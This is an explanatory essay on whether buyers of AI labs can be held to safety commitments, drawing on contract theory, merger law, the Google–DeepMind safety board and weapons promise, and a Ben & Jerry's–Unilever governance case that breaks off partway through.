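# Can safety commitments made in AI lab acquisitions be enforced?

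## What a safety commitment in an acquisition is, and who could enforce it

A safety commitment is a promise by the buyer of an artificial intelligence (AI) lab, a firm that develops AI models, about who will oversee the lab's technology after the sale, when the lab may release it, or what customers may do with it. The seller may ask for this promise, just as a family selling a newspaper may ask the new owner to leave the editors alone. When Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained the promise of a safety board. The demand can also come from a public authority whose approval the buyer needs.

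The buyer makes a safety commitment when it most wants the deal, but the commitment has to hold years later, when the buyer owns the lab and may regret making it.

### What the buyer gets

The buyer usually purchases the lab's shares. The lab remains a company with its own name, staff and contracts, and its debts and promises to outsiders stay in force, but the buyer can now give it orders. Many US companies incorporate in Delaware, where section 141(k) of the Delaware Code lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders normally need cause, and if one class of shares elects its own director, only that class can remove that director without cause. These exceptions offer little protection against a buyer of the whole company, who holds every class of share and can ordinarily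 rewrite the charter. Delaware courts also expect the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to run it in the parent's interests. The buyer can therefore abolish a safety board that exists only in the lab's internal rules.

The buyer has acquired what economists call residual control. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner of the asset. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more.

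They used the idea to explain why a takeover can make things worse even when the buyer keeps the old owner on as manager and leaves prices and pay as they were. The new owner, they argued, "cannot commit himself to intervene selectively". Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody managed to list in advance, so nobody can list the occasions on which the owner will refrain from using them. A buyer that promises to leave an AI lab alone is making this kind of commitment.

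The formal model has two periods. In the first, each firm's manager makes investments that no contract can describe. In the second, the owner of each asset makes the production decisions for it, which Grossman and Hart label *q* and which were too complex to specify at the start. The parties can renegotiate at that point, and because they know the same facts and bargaining costs nothing, they reach an efficient decision whoever the owner is. Ownership determines how they divide the gains, and therefore how much reason each manager has to invest in the first period.

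The decision to release a model that nobody has yet trained is close to a pure case of *q*. The economic model's conclusion that bargaining fixes the problem applies less well here, because most of the people whom an unsafe release would harm take no part in the bargaining. A founder and an owner can therefore agree on terms that suit them both and leave everyone else worse off.

Written promises still have some value, because the owner holds only the control that the contract has not given away. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, treats this residual control as a good that it is sometimes efficient to divide between several owners. A safety commitment attempts to divide it by giving the buyer everything except, for example, the final decision on releasing a model.

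*Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) examines what happens to unwritten promises when a company is taken over. It argues that companies depend on implicit contracts. Employees learn skills that are useless elsewhere, and suppliers buy specialized equipment, because they trust the managers to reward them later. Shareholders choose managers who will keep such promises even when breaking them would be profitable. A hostile bidder removes those managers, and control passes to somebody "who is not committed to upholding the implicit contracts". The bidder can then recover part of the takeover premium by breaking them.

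Shleifer and Summers confined the argument to hostile takeovers and warned against applying it to friendly mergers. It therefore does not directly apply to founders who negotiate the sale of their lab. But the two economists also doubted that friendly buyers stay friendly, and pointed to Lawrence Tisch, who rescued the broadcaster CBS and then dismissed hundreds of employees. They noted that breach is an important source of gain only when it is a surprise, since people who expect it will not rely on trust. Founders can anticipate a breach, and because a friendly buyer needs their cooperation, they have leverage to get terms in writing. They lose most of that leverage at closing, when ownership passes.

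### A specimen clause

One invented clause will serve as a yardstick for all the cases:

> The buyer will not release any model above a stated capability threshold without the approval of a safety board of five members, three of them independent.

This clause is much more precise than a promise to develop AI responsibly, but it has gaps. "Release" could mean a public launch, a sale to a few business customers, or use by the buyer's own engineers. If the lab runs the tests that place a model above or below the threshold, the lab decides when the clause applies. The clause does not settle who appoints the three independent members, whom they must be independent of, who can dismiss them, or whether they may see the test results. It also does not cover what the lab trains, how well the lab guards its models, or how much it spends on safety research. Under Grossman and Hart's rule, the owner makes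 each of these decisions.

Delaware law leaves room for such a clause. In 2024 the state added section 122(18) to its General Corporation Law, after doubts arose about whether such agreements were valid. A corporation may now agree by contract with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions without the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". That wording closely fits a clause requiring a safety board's consent before the company releases a model. If the company breaks the contract, the remedies depend on the law governing the contract.

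The contract cannot override the company's charter, and the other party must be a stockholder acting in that capacity. Once the buyer owns every share, the most obvious other party is the buyer itself, which can excuse its own subsidiary from the promise. Founders who sign while they still hold stock may keep their rights after they sell, but the section does not settle whether they do. Keeping some stock would be safer. A founder with a separate class of shares could even appoint a director under the charter, though the buyer would then own less than the whole company and would presumably pay less for it.

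### The sellers

The founders have the most obvious interest in holding the buyer to its word, and contract is their only tool. They can ask for any lawful term the buyer will accept, so they can seek a wider range of commitments than any other possible enforcer, but they may be unable to enforce those commitments after the sale. Merger agreements between public companies sometimes include promises on what lawyers call social issues, such as board seats or the location of headquarters. But they rarely include any means of enforcing those promises, according to *Chancery Court Refuses to Dismiss Action to Enforce Post Merger Covenant* (2020), a commentary in the Vanderbilt Law Review's online edition.

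The case behind that commentary shows how a promise made to a company's founders can fail. The Dolan family founded the cable company Cablevision and in 2015 agreed to its sale to the European group Altice for $17.7 billion. The family had wanted to keep News12, a group of local news channels, but gave it up in return for a covenant that Altice would run News12 substantially according to its existing business plan through at least 2020. The plan called for 462 full-time-equivalent staff and allowed Altice to change course if News12 lost $60 million or more. According to the family's complaint, Altice laid off about 70 people within a year of closing the deal and then planned to cut a tenth of the staff every year.

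Altice answered that the covenant had lapsed at closing. The merger agreement listed the promises that would survive it, and the News12 covenant was not among them. Another clause denied rights to anyone who was not a party, and the Dolans, who received over $2.2 billion from the sale, were not named as parties. On this reading, nobody could enforce the covenant. Altice accepted that consequence and argued that if the Dolans thought they had obtained more, they had negotiated a bad deal.

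In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Dolan v. Altice USA, Inc.* (2019), Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights refused to dismiss the family's contract claim. He found the agreement ambiguous and wanted evidence of what the parties had intended before he would treat the covenant as "nugatory placation". Two News12 anchors who had joined the suit lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim over a particular breach, even though Altice planned to lay them off among the first. The ruling only allowed the family to continue the case, which then settled. Newsday reported that Altice agreed to employ at least 371 full-time workers through February 2023.

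A family with billions of dollars, its own lawyers and a number in the contract got about four-fifths of that number, but for a longer period. A court order that both sides had accepted also prevented further layoffs while the case ran. Much of the trouble came from drafting. A survival clause that listed the covenant, and one sentence giving the founders the right to sue, would have defeated Altice's two main arguments.

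### Competition authorities

Competition authorities have far more power than founders. They can delay a merger, go to court to stop it, or approve it only on certain conditions. *Behavioral Merger Remedies*, a 2011 white paper by Kwoka and Moss for the American Antitrust Institute, divides these conditions into two kinds. A structural remedy creates or preserves independent firms, typically by making the merging companies sell a business. The new owner then competes out of self-interest, so the authority has little left to supervise. A behavioral remedy lets the companies combine fully and sets rules for how the merged firm operates.

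Global Competition Review's *Merger Remedies Guide* (2020) lists the usual behavioral rules, including duties to license technology, deal with rivals on equal terms, and keep one division's information from another. When the retailer Staples bought Essendant, an office products wholesaler, in 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission made it wall off Essendant's data about customers who competed with Staples. The specimen clause is clearly behavioral. Kwoka and Moss see a paradox in all such rules, because the authority permits a merger and then requires the merged firm to ignore the incentives the merger created.

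The larger difficulty is that the authority must tie its conditions to a harm to competition. In the United States, the test comes from section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main federal merger statute. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024), it forbids one company to buy another if the deal may substantially reduce competition or "tend to create a monopoly". *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025), an article in the Texas Law Review, argues for applying the monopoly wording as a separate test. Even then, the test would concern market power, so it would treat a cautious lab and a reckless one the same if they had the same customers and rivals.

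The core test in European law is similar. Article 2(3) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the EU Merger Regulation, requires the European Commission to prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition in the common market or a substantial part of it. The Lendület-HPOPs Research Group's *EU Merger Control and the Public Interest* (2016) explains that the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over mergers above the regulation's size thresholds, so a national government cannot run a second competition review with its own conditions.

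Article 21(4) offers a narrow way around this. According to the European Union's 2016 note to the OECD, it lets member states take appropriate measures to protect legitimate interests other than competition. The regulation recognizes public security, plurality of the media, and prudential rules, which govern the soundness of banks and insurers. A government that wants to protect any other interest must bring it to the Commission first. A government worried that a lab's models could help someone build a weapon might well invoke public security, but one worried about chatbots that mislead their users would probably have to go to the Commission. In either case, the national government, not the Commission, would have to devise and enforce the measure.

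A lawyer could argue that if two labs compete for customers partly on how safe their models are, a merger between them might weaken competition on safety, much as it might raise prices. The argument is respectable, but it needs two labs that compete closely, and it fits badly when a large technology company buys a research lab with few products. It also points to the wrong remedy, because the natural way to fix lost competition is to preserve or restore a competitor, and a five-member board does neither.

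Merger law can protect more than competition, as it does in South Africa. The country's Competition Act also requires the authorities to consider a list of public interests, including employment, the effect on a region or an industry, and the position of small firms and of firms owned by historically disadvantaged people. When Walmart bought the retailer Massmart in 2011, the Competition Tribunal banned job cuts resulting from the merger for two years. Under a law like this, the Dolan family would have had a public body to turn to. But AI safety is not on the list, so even this test would cover the specimen clause only if the legislature added AI safety.

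### Takeover, security and charity authorities

Three other kinds of public body have some hold over a buyer, each within its own limits.

Britain's Takeover Panel supervises bids for companies, chiefly public ones, under its Takeover Code. It protects shareholders and keeps the bidding orderly, but it does not judge whether a deal is good for the world, so it cannot demand a safety board. A bidder must, however, keep any formal "post-offer undertaking" it chooses to give, and the Panel can call for reports, require an independent supervisor, and go to court to enforce it. The specimen clause would suit this procedure fairly well if a bidder volunteered it. The Code would not normally cover a bid for a private lab, as DeepMind was.

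National security bodies can also impose conditions on an acquisition. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, can make a foreign buyer accept conditions that reduce a security risk arising from the deal. These conditions typically govern who may see sensitive technology and who may sit on the board. Some governments go further and take a golden share, which lets them veto specified decisions. The committee's power could cover a limit on releasing models with military uses, but could not easily cover a limit on models that give bad medical advice. The committee also has no authority when one American company buys another, which excludes many of the most likely sales. Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 covers domestic buyers too and lists AI as a sensitive sector, but the government must still show a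 risk to national security.

State attorneys general in the United States supervise charities on the public's behalf. If a charity owns or controls a lab, they can insist that the charity's assets keep serving its stated purpose. If that purpose includes the safe development of AI, a release board is a natural commitment to request, and the attorney general can sue over a breach. No other public authority's remit comes as close to covering safety itself. But this power depends entirely on the charity, because a lab that began as an ordinary business has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

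### What a binding commitment needs

A promise that would bind an unwilling owner needs five things, and a failure in one can undo the other four.

1. A precise duty. Kwoka and Moss point to regulated telephone and electricity companies that kept to their price caps and let quality slip, because a regulator can specify a price far more easily than quality. "Safe" is a quality. "No release without a recorded vote of the board" is closer to a price.

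2. Someone with standing, who also wants to use it. The News12 anchors had every reason to sue and no right to. A public agency may have the opposite problem: its leaders and policies change, as Kwoka and Moss note, and an order that one administration negotiated may not interest the next.

3. A way to detect a breach. Outsiders do not sit in the meetings where a company decides to launch. Grossman and Hart remark in a footnote that the right to audit may itself be a residual right, in which case it passes to the buyer unless the contract reserves it. Authorities often rely on complaints from the people a breach has hurt, who may depend on the merged firm for their living, or on a monitoring trustee, an independent checker whom the company usually pays.

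4. A sanction that hurts. Contract law is weak here. Courts award damages for the claimant's own loss, and founders who have already received their money may lose nothing measurable when the buyer releases a model too early. They cannot simply write a huge fine into the contract either, since common-law courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum that they regard as a penalty.

5. Survival through reorganization. The duty must outlast the closing, which was the Dolans' difficulty, and then outlast the buyer's later rearrangements. If only the lab has made the promise, the owner can move the researchers and the models to a sister company and leave the safety board in charge of an empty shell. The clause has to cover the parent, its affiliates and whoever later acquires the technology.

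Economists of law enforcement say a sanction deters a breach when *p* × *S* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that somebody proves the breach, *S* is the cost of the sanction to the buyer, and *G* is what the buyer gains by breaking the promise. Suppose that launching without the board's approval is worth $200 million and that the sanction is $500 million. Suppose also that outsiders notice half of such breaches and can prove 60 percent of those they notice, so *p* is 0.3. The expected sanction is then $150 million, which is less than the gain, so a buyer who cares only about money goes ahead. To deter that buyer, *p* must rise above 0.4 or the sanction above roughly $667 million.

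This calculation leaves out reputation, which may matter a good deal to a company that wants to buy other labs or keep its researchers. It also treats *G* as fixed. In practice, the gain from release is likely to grow with the model's capability, while a contractual sanction stays at the level the parties set, so the promise could weaken as the stakes rise.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, takes away *G* instead of adding to *S*. This is why the Dolans asked the court to make Altice perform the covenant, and why the specimen clause would need the same remedy. The court has to issue the injunction before the launch, because it cannot undo the release once the buyer has published a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy.

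## Google and DeepMind: the safety board promised in 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the London lab in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Facebook had offered more money, so the founders could set conditions that most sellers could not. They asked for limits on what Google could do with their technology.

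### What Google agreed to

Google promised DeepMind's founders an ethics and safety board and agreed not to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. Some accounts also include a ban on surveillance. A separate contract reportedly covered the control of AGI. The evidence for these terms varies considerably in quality.

The board is the best documented of these commitments. News of it came out within days of the sale. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. Hassabis later confirmed on the record that the board existed.

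The evidence for the weapons promise is also fairly strong. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, Perrigo (2025) wrote that Hassabis had extracted a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo said that Hassabis had signed a contract to this effect in 2014, Hassabis explained why circumstances had changed and did not dispute that there had been a contract. This is good evidence that Google made the promise, but it doesn't show how the promise was worded.

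There is much less evidence for the AGI contract. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the acquisition. According to *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, 9to5Google's summary of Hodson's article, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, no matter when. The board's membership was unknown, though all three DeepMind founders were rumored to be on it.

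Hodson attributed this to one unnamed person familiar with the deal, who also said the agreement had legal force. Futurism, which covered the same article, noted that some of Hodson's anonymous sources doubted DeepMind would ever build AGI. If they were right, Google gave up very little in the agreement.

Neither company has published the contract. Outsiders do not know who the parties were, which country's law governs it, when it ends or what happens if somebody breaks it. They also cannot be sure that the weapons promise and the AGI clause were in the same document.

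### A board that met once

The fullest account of what followed is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind that the magazine Colossus excerpted. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book is well informed about Hassabis's side of the story but may favor it.

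According to Mallaby, the safety board met once, in August 2015, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and reached no conclusions. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. That December, Musk helped launch OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis felt that they had used what they learned at the meeting against him.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) also describes a single meeting at SpaceX, but from Musk's side. Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff at the time, recalled that Musk left convinced that Google did not intend to limit its own power. In both accounts the board did nothing, though they differ on who acted in bad faith.

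The specimen clause in the previous section does not specify whom the independent members of a safety board must be independent of. They obviously need to be independent of the buyer, but DeepMind also needed members who would not start a competitor. This was hard to ensure because the people who knew most about advanced AI in 2015 were often the most tempted to build it.

DeepMind would not disclose who sat on the board or what it discussed. In January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, a reporter asked Hassabis whether he would make any information about the board public. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. If Mallaby is right, the board had already held its only meeting. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017) described Hassabis's reply as the only on-record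 answer the newspaper had received in three years of asking.

In October 2017 DeepMind launched an ethics unit to study the effects of AI on society. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that this was not the board promised in the acquisition. The new unit was public and had a research agenda, while the board that was supposed to hold the power was still secret.

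### Project Mario

In 2015, Google reorganized under a new parent company, Alphabet, which was meant to hold fairly separate businesses. DeepMind's founders responded to the loss of the board by trying to make DeepMind one of those businesses, with its own constitution. They called the effort Project Mario.

The plan would have put DeepMind under a board of nine: three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority required five votes, so if each company's members voted as a block, neither company could win a dispute without at least two of the independents. Whoever chose the independents would therefore have had a great deal of influence over DeepMind. The plan was still far stronger than the 2014 promise, because this board could have outvoted Alphabet rather than only advising it. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the founders were trying to get back part of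 the residual control they had sold.

The two sides reached a term sheet in 2016. That November Sundar Pichai, then Google's chief executive, objected to the plan. DeepMind's leaders secured $5 billion in pledges from outside backers so that they could leave and start again. A second term sheet in 2018, with $15 billion of funding for a more independent DeepMind, also collapsed.

A term sheet summarizes the main points of a deal before the lawyers write the contract, and it normally states that it is not binding. English courts will not enforce a bare agreement to negotiate. Delaware law offers somewhat more protection. Its Supreme Court held in *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013) that a company that promises to negotiate in good faith along the lines of a term sheet, and breaks that promise, may owe damages for the lost deal. But DeepMind was a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet, so it could hardly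 have sued its parent for abandoning the negotiations.

The talks lasted until April 2021, when Google ended them. Parmy Olson first reported this in the Wall Street Journal the following month. According to Singh's (2021) summary of Olson's report, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Although the founders had asked in 2014 for a check on Google, the company instead assigned the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

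The founders failed because anyone who left would have had to leave behind the code, the patents and Google's computers. They still had more leverage than most sellers have after closing, because a research lab is worth little without its researchers, and $5 billion in outside pledges made a walkout believable. The proposed funding of $15 billion, three times those pledges, suggests that Google took the threat seriously, though it does not prove it.

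Google also had a reasonable case. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) noted that Google was paying for DeepMind's large losses and was eager for some commercial return. Under the nine-member plan, Google would have kept paying while holding a third of the votes. A chief executive who agreed to that would have had to justify it to shareholders, particularly if AI became the company's most important technology.

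After OpenAI's ChatGPT became hugely popular, Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and had more power inside Google than ever. The separate lab that Project Mario was meant to protect no longer existed.

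### The health reviewers

DeepMind did have one oversight body that met, saw documents and published its findings, the Independent Review Panel of DeepMind Health. This division built software for hospitals. Its main product, the Streams app, alerted doctors to patients with acute kidney injury.

DeepMind appointed the panel in 2016. Its members were outsiders from medicine, technology and public life, and the former member of Parliament Julian Huppert chaired it. They could commission audits and publish their findings. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test the app.

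In its second annual report, in June 2018, the panel asked what would stop Alphabet from ordering DeepMind Health to break the commitments it had made beyond what the law required. The panel also asked how much a new chief executive could undo. It urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet so that its commitments would last.

Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that the panel would close. The company argued that it had designed the panel for a British business, and that a British panel was unlikely to suit a product Google wanted to take worldwide. This argument has some merit, because a panel of mostly British public figures would have struggled to judge a hospital contract in Ohio or India. But Google could have widened or replaced the panel, and the argument does not explain why the panel had to close just as the risk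 its members had described came about.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2019 that the panel's relationship with DeepMind had been difficult for some time, with disagreements over access to information, whether the panel's recommendations should be binding, and how independent DeepMind could be from Google. DeepMind had created the panel voluntarily, and no outsider had a right to keep it open.

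Each hospital trust had its own contract with DeepMind, so it could refuse the new owner, which the nine respected reviewers could not do despite their right to publish. DeepMind had told the public that it would never connect patient data to Google accounts or services, and when the move was announced it stressed that the hospitals controlled the data. Google needed the trusts to agree to new contracts. Most did in 2019, but Yeovil's did not.

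### What became of the weapons promise

For some years, Google's own policy overlapped with much of its promise to DeepMind. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles in which it said it would not build weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. That year it also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

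The principles were broader than the 2014 promise in that they covered the whole of Google. But they banned weapons rather than all military use, which left room for military logistics, planning and intelligence work that the promise ruled out. They were also only a policy, which Google could change whenever it liked.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of banned applications from its AI principles. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that large language models had become widely available and that Western democratic values were under threat. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he said, adding that he was confident in Google's committees and senior staff. Two months later he told Perrigo that Google's principles had not changed and had always come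 down to weighing benefits against harms.

That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 text. Unlike a promise to weigh each case, a list of things a company will not do is meant to apply even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. Hassabis's argument about geopolitics is more serious. A democracy facing a well-armed dictatorship may need good AI, and someone who made a promise in 2014 could sincerely come to regret it. But people could come to regret most promises worth enforcing, so his argument supports renegotiating the promise openly with whoever has the right to insist on it.

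In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed an agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork for The Intercept through a lawsuit and reported on it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

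In late April 2026 Google went further and agreed to supply AI for classified work. According to press reports, the agreement let the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. It included a statement that the system "should not be used" to spy on the American population en masse, or to run autonomous weapons without adequate human control. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it required Google to help adjust the safety settings when the government asked. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

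The wording about weapons is a safety commitment of a sort. It has an identifiable subject and mentions target selection, but it imposes no duty, since "should not" is weaker than "must not", and it gives no one the power to stop a breach.

Google's internal checks have had some effect. Bloomberg News reported that in February 2026 Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. So the committees that Hassabis trusted could block a project that was plainly about weapons, but they did not block an agreement under which Google cannot know what the weapons projects are.

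More than 600 employees also asked Pichai to refuse classified work. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday. Resignations hurt Google somewhat, since AI researchers are scarce and its rivals are hiring, but they had not changed the contract.

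### Who could have sued

Of the promises Google made in 2014, the one against military use would have been the better one to take to court. "No military use" is reasonably precise, though a lawyer could argue over whether it covers a cloud service that an army uses for payroll. It is also a promise not to do something, and English courts will usually enforce a clear promise of that kind by injunction without requiring the claimant to prove a loss. If English law governs the contract, which is plausible for a London company but unconfirmed, the claimant would have had a decent remedy that avoided the weakness of damages.

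The AGI clause is much vaguer, because there is no generally accepted definition of AGI. Hassabis told Perrigo that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, and suggested testing whether a system could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew. Others in the industry count a system as AGI once it can do most economically valuable work. Google might meet that definition years before it meets Hassabis's. Unless the contract specifies which definition applies, the company could sell a very powerful model for years while maintaining in good faith that the Ethics Board's role under the clause had not yet begun.

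Enforcing the agreement also requires someone with standing to sue. If the parties were Google and DeepMind, as the 1843 account implies, neither would have gone to court, because Google has owned DeepMind since the sale closed. If the founders signed in their own names, they could have sued. English law also lets an outsider enforce a contract made for that outsider's benefit, but the parties can exclude this right, and companies routinely do. The Dolans, by contrast, could base their arguments on a public merger agreement. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's got its independent board written into its merger agreement with Unilever, which gave the board terms it could go to court over.

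Even if a founder had standing to sue, Google could have argued that the founders had agreed to drop the promise, since parties to a contract can release each other from it. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that ended Google's weapons ban and told TIME that "we've updated things", and Google's lawyers would have cited both against him. Google quite possibly never breached the weapons promise, because the people entitled to enforce it released Google from it. Researchers who joined DeepMind because of the promise would have had no say, and neither would people harmed by the weapons.

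Proving a breach would also have been difficult. A claimant without the contract could not show what it forbids, and evidence of what Google does is hard to get. The public learned the terms of the 2025 deal because The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and many of the 400-odd pages released were heavily redacted. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for Google's paperwork on classified networks. Evidence of how soldiers use the models on those networks would be even harder to get, and Google may not have it.

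The penalty appears to have been close to nothing, but the direct gain was small too. The contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 0.1% of Alphabet's $350 billion revenue in 2024, so even a modest but credible penalty might have outweighed it. The gain went beyond the contract's price, however. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company insisted on limits to military use. Any AI company could see from this that it might lose far more than one contract by refusing. The founders had planned in 2014 for a buyer who might be greedy, but probably not for a government that would punish the buyer for keeping its word.

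Reorganization also made the promise about "DeepMind's technology" harder to apply, because DeepMind is no longer a separate lab. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, whose researchers invented much of the technology behind modern language models, and the Gemini models come from both teams. It would now be hard to separate the part of Gemini covered by a 2014 contract from the rest. A merger for ordinary commercial reasons was enough to blur the promise, whether or not Google intended to escape it.

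### Hassabis's verdict

Hassabis concluded from all this that safety "isn't about governance structures," as he told Mallaby. He had wanted an arrangement that would work without trust, but had come to think that this was very difficult in practice. He thought a governance board would probably do the wrong thing in a crisis, and a charter would probably set the wrong limits because nobody can foresee the technology years in advance. He therefore put his effort into earning trust inside Google, so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up.

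The people who drafted the 2014 terms could not have foreseen ChatGPT, and the SpaceX meeting showed that eminent outsiders can make a useless board. But the failures of 2015 to 2021 are weak evidence against governance structures in general. The safety board had no known powers and met once, and Google never allowed the stronger nine-member board to exist. Hassabis concluded from these failures that structures do not work, but it would be just as reasonable to conclude that founders should settle the structure before they sell.

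Hassabis's alternative to a board, personal influence, has a worse defect because nobody can enforce it. It creates no duty that a court could enforce and gives nobody a right to complain. If a board may give way in a crisis, so may an executive, who has shares in the company, colleagues to keep happy and no obligation to publish a reason. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the influence is working, since Hassabis may have talked Google out of something much worse than the classified agreement or may not have tried.

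Influence also ends when the person leaves the job. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead the unit and answer to Pichai. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to help influence what was coming. He may well continue to influence Pichai. But if the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement still exists, and if it works as Hodson's source described, the clause Hassabis negotiated could take effect just after he has handed over daily control of the lab.

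Hassabis has returned to the idea of formal rules, this time from outside the company. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026), a commentary from July, describes his proposal for a standards body within the US government to oversee the companies building the most advanced models. He modeled it on FINRA, the organization that polices American stockbrokers. The new body's authority would come from the government, so Google could not dissolve it by reorganizing a subsidiary.

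## Unilever and Ben & Jerry's: an independent board written into the merger agreement

The consumer goods group Unilever bought the Vermont ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total, according to Unilever (2000). Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield had founded the company in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues such as military spending and gay rights. To win the company, Unilever agreed to leave Ben & Jerry's social mission to a board that Unilever would not control. This arrangement is the closest parallel to an AI safety board that anyone has tested in court. The contract is public because Cohen attached it to a court filing, *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), whereas DeepMind's contract remains unpublished.

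Both sides intended the board to be permanent. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said this permanence set the deal apart. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said. The directors and the company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, later quoted that remark against Unilever in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

### What the board controlled

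The agreement created an eleven-member board. Seven seats, known as Class I, went to existing Ben & Jerry's directors who wanted to stay and to people those directors chose. Meadowbrook Lane, a socially minded investment group, picked two members, Unilever picked one, and the chief executive had the last seat. Directors served one-year terms. Each class nominated its own candidates, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could not remove a Class I director unless a majority of that class asked it to in writing, so it gave up an owner's usual power to replace the board.

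The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. A majority could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if it reasonably found the step inconsistent with the brand's integrity. The agreement included no such veto for the social mission, only a duty to work with the chief executive on it.

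Unilever, acting through its US subsidiary Conopco, had primary responsibility for finance, operations and everything else that the agreement did not assign to the board. This wording nearly matches the definition of residual control. Unilever also decided the annual business plan when the two sides could not agree on one. Although the board could veto some of the chief executive's decisions, Unilever appointed, paid and dismissed the chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith.

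### Who could sue

Section 9.07 of the agreement denied rights to anyone who was not a party. After closing, the parties were Conopco and Ben & Jerry's, which Conopco owned. The lawyers wrote exceptions for particular promises.

| Subject | Who decides | Who may enforce the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | Each class of directors | Any director in office just before the breach, or a rejected nominee |
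| Social mission and brand | The board | Only the parties |
| Chief executive | Unilever, after consultation | Only the parties |
| Annual charitable funding | A formula sets the sum and the board allocates it | Only the parties |
| One-time gift of at least $5 million to the foundation | The agreement fixes it | The foundation |
| Headcount, Vermont presence, living wage | The agreement fixes them | Two named individuals acting jointly, with Unilever paying their legal fees |

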